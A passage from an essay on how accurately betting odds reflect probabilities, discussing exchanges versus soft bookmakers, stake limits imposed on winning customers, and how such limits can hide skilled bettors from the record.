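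Part of an exchange's advantage may come from how researchers convert odds into probabilities, since normalising works better for Betfair's prices than for those of soft bookmakers. A better formula would reduce the gap. The matches are also about twenty years old, and soft bookmakers may now copy informed prices faster.

Buchdahl's more recent record supports the same conclusion. Bets at odds that looked too high compared with Pinnacle's earned almost the predicted return, so when Pinnacle's odds differed greatly from another bookmaker's, Pinnacle's were usually more accurate. Pinnacle's average log loss can still be similar to Bet365's because such large differences are rare.

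None of these comparisons isolates the effect of account limits, because Betfair and Pinnacle also differ from soft bookmakers in their costs, customers and margins. The evidence is consistent with restrictions letting individual bookmakers' errors persist but doing little to reduce the accuracy of average odds in major leagues, where informed bettors can still bet elsewhere.

### Posted prices and prices open to large bets

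Bookmakers do not always let a customer bet much at the odds they post. Grant and colleagues quote a 2016 report in *The Guardian* about a Bet365 customer who lost £23,000 on horse races and received a higher maximum stake. The next day she won £47,000, and Bet365 cut her maximum on racing to £1. She still saw the same odds as everyone else, but her bets were now too small to have any real influence on them.

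The maximum stake determines which errors are worth correcting:

smallest expected return worth pursuing = cost of research / maximum stake

If research on a match costs €500, a bettor who can stake €25,000 needs an expected return of 2% to cover it, while a bettor limited to €1,000 needs 50%. Someone who can use the same research at several bookmakers or for several matches can accept a lower return, but small limits still leave more errors in the odds uncorrected. Odds that stayed the same while the bookmaker was accepting €25,000 bets are therefore better evidence of a result's probability than identical odds with a €20 limit.

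Betfair displays the amount available at each price, as in Whelan's example of England against Serbia, so a forecaster can see whether thousands of pounds are available at a surprising price or only a few. Bookmakers' websites rarely show this, and the maximum bet may differ between customers. A sharp bookmaker's opening odds also call for caution, because it publishes them before it is willing to accept large bets.

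Limits could do the most harm in minor leagues, because even sharp bookmakers and exchanges attract less money there. Fewer people find it worthwhile to research the teams, and soft bookmakers have a less reliable price to copy. But there is little direct evidence of this. Grant and colleagues studied only major leagues because betting volumes are much smaller elsewhere. Kaunitz and colleagues pooled all 818 leagues in their calibration results, so errors in the smallest leagues could go unnoticed.

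### When nobody seems to win

If a bookmaker removes the bettors who spot errors in its odds, this greatly weakens the common argument that odds must be accurate because nobody can make a steady profit from them. The argument is reasonable if anyone who spots an error can keep betting until the price changes.

Suppose a soft bookmaker has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 have an expected return of 5% and the rest lose 5% on average. Each would place 500 bets if allowed, but the bookmaker stops the 20 skilled customers after 50. They then account for only 1,000 of its 491,000 bets, or 0.2%, instead of 2%. Its records would contain almost no long winning runs, even if its odds remained as easy to beat.

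The contest Levitt studied avoids this problem because nobody limited entrants for choosing well. Their results looked like coin tosses, and past success did not predict later success. But each entrant made at most 85 picks, so the standard error of a success rate was more than five percentage points. An entrant with a true success rate of 55%, enough for a good profit, would have been hard to tell apart from the rest.

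Simulated bets on posted odds are better evidence about the odds than real bets are, because they don't depend on whom the bookmaker accepts. However, the margin can still hide sizeable errors in the odds.
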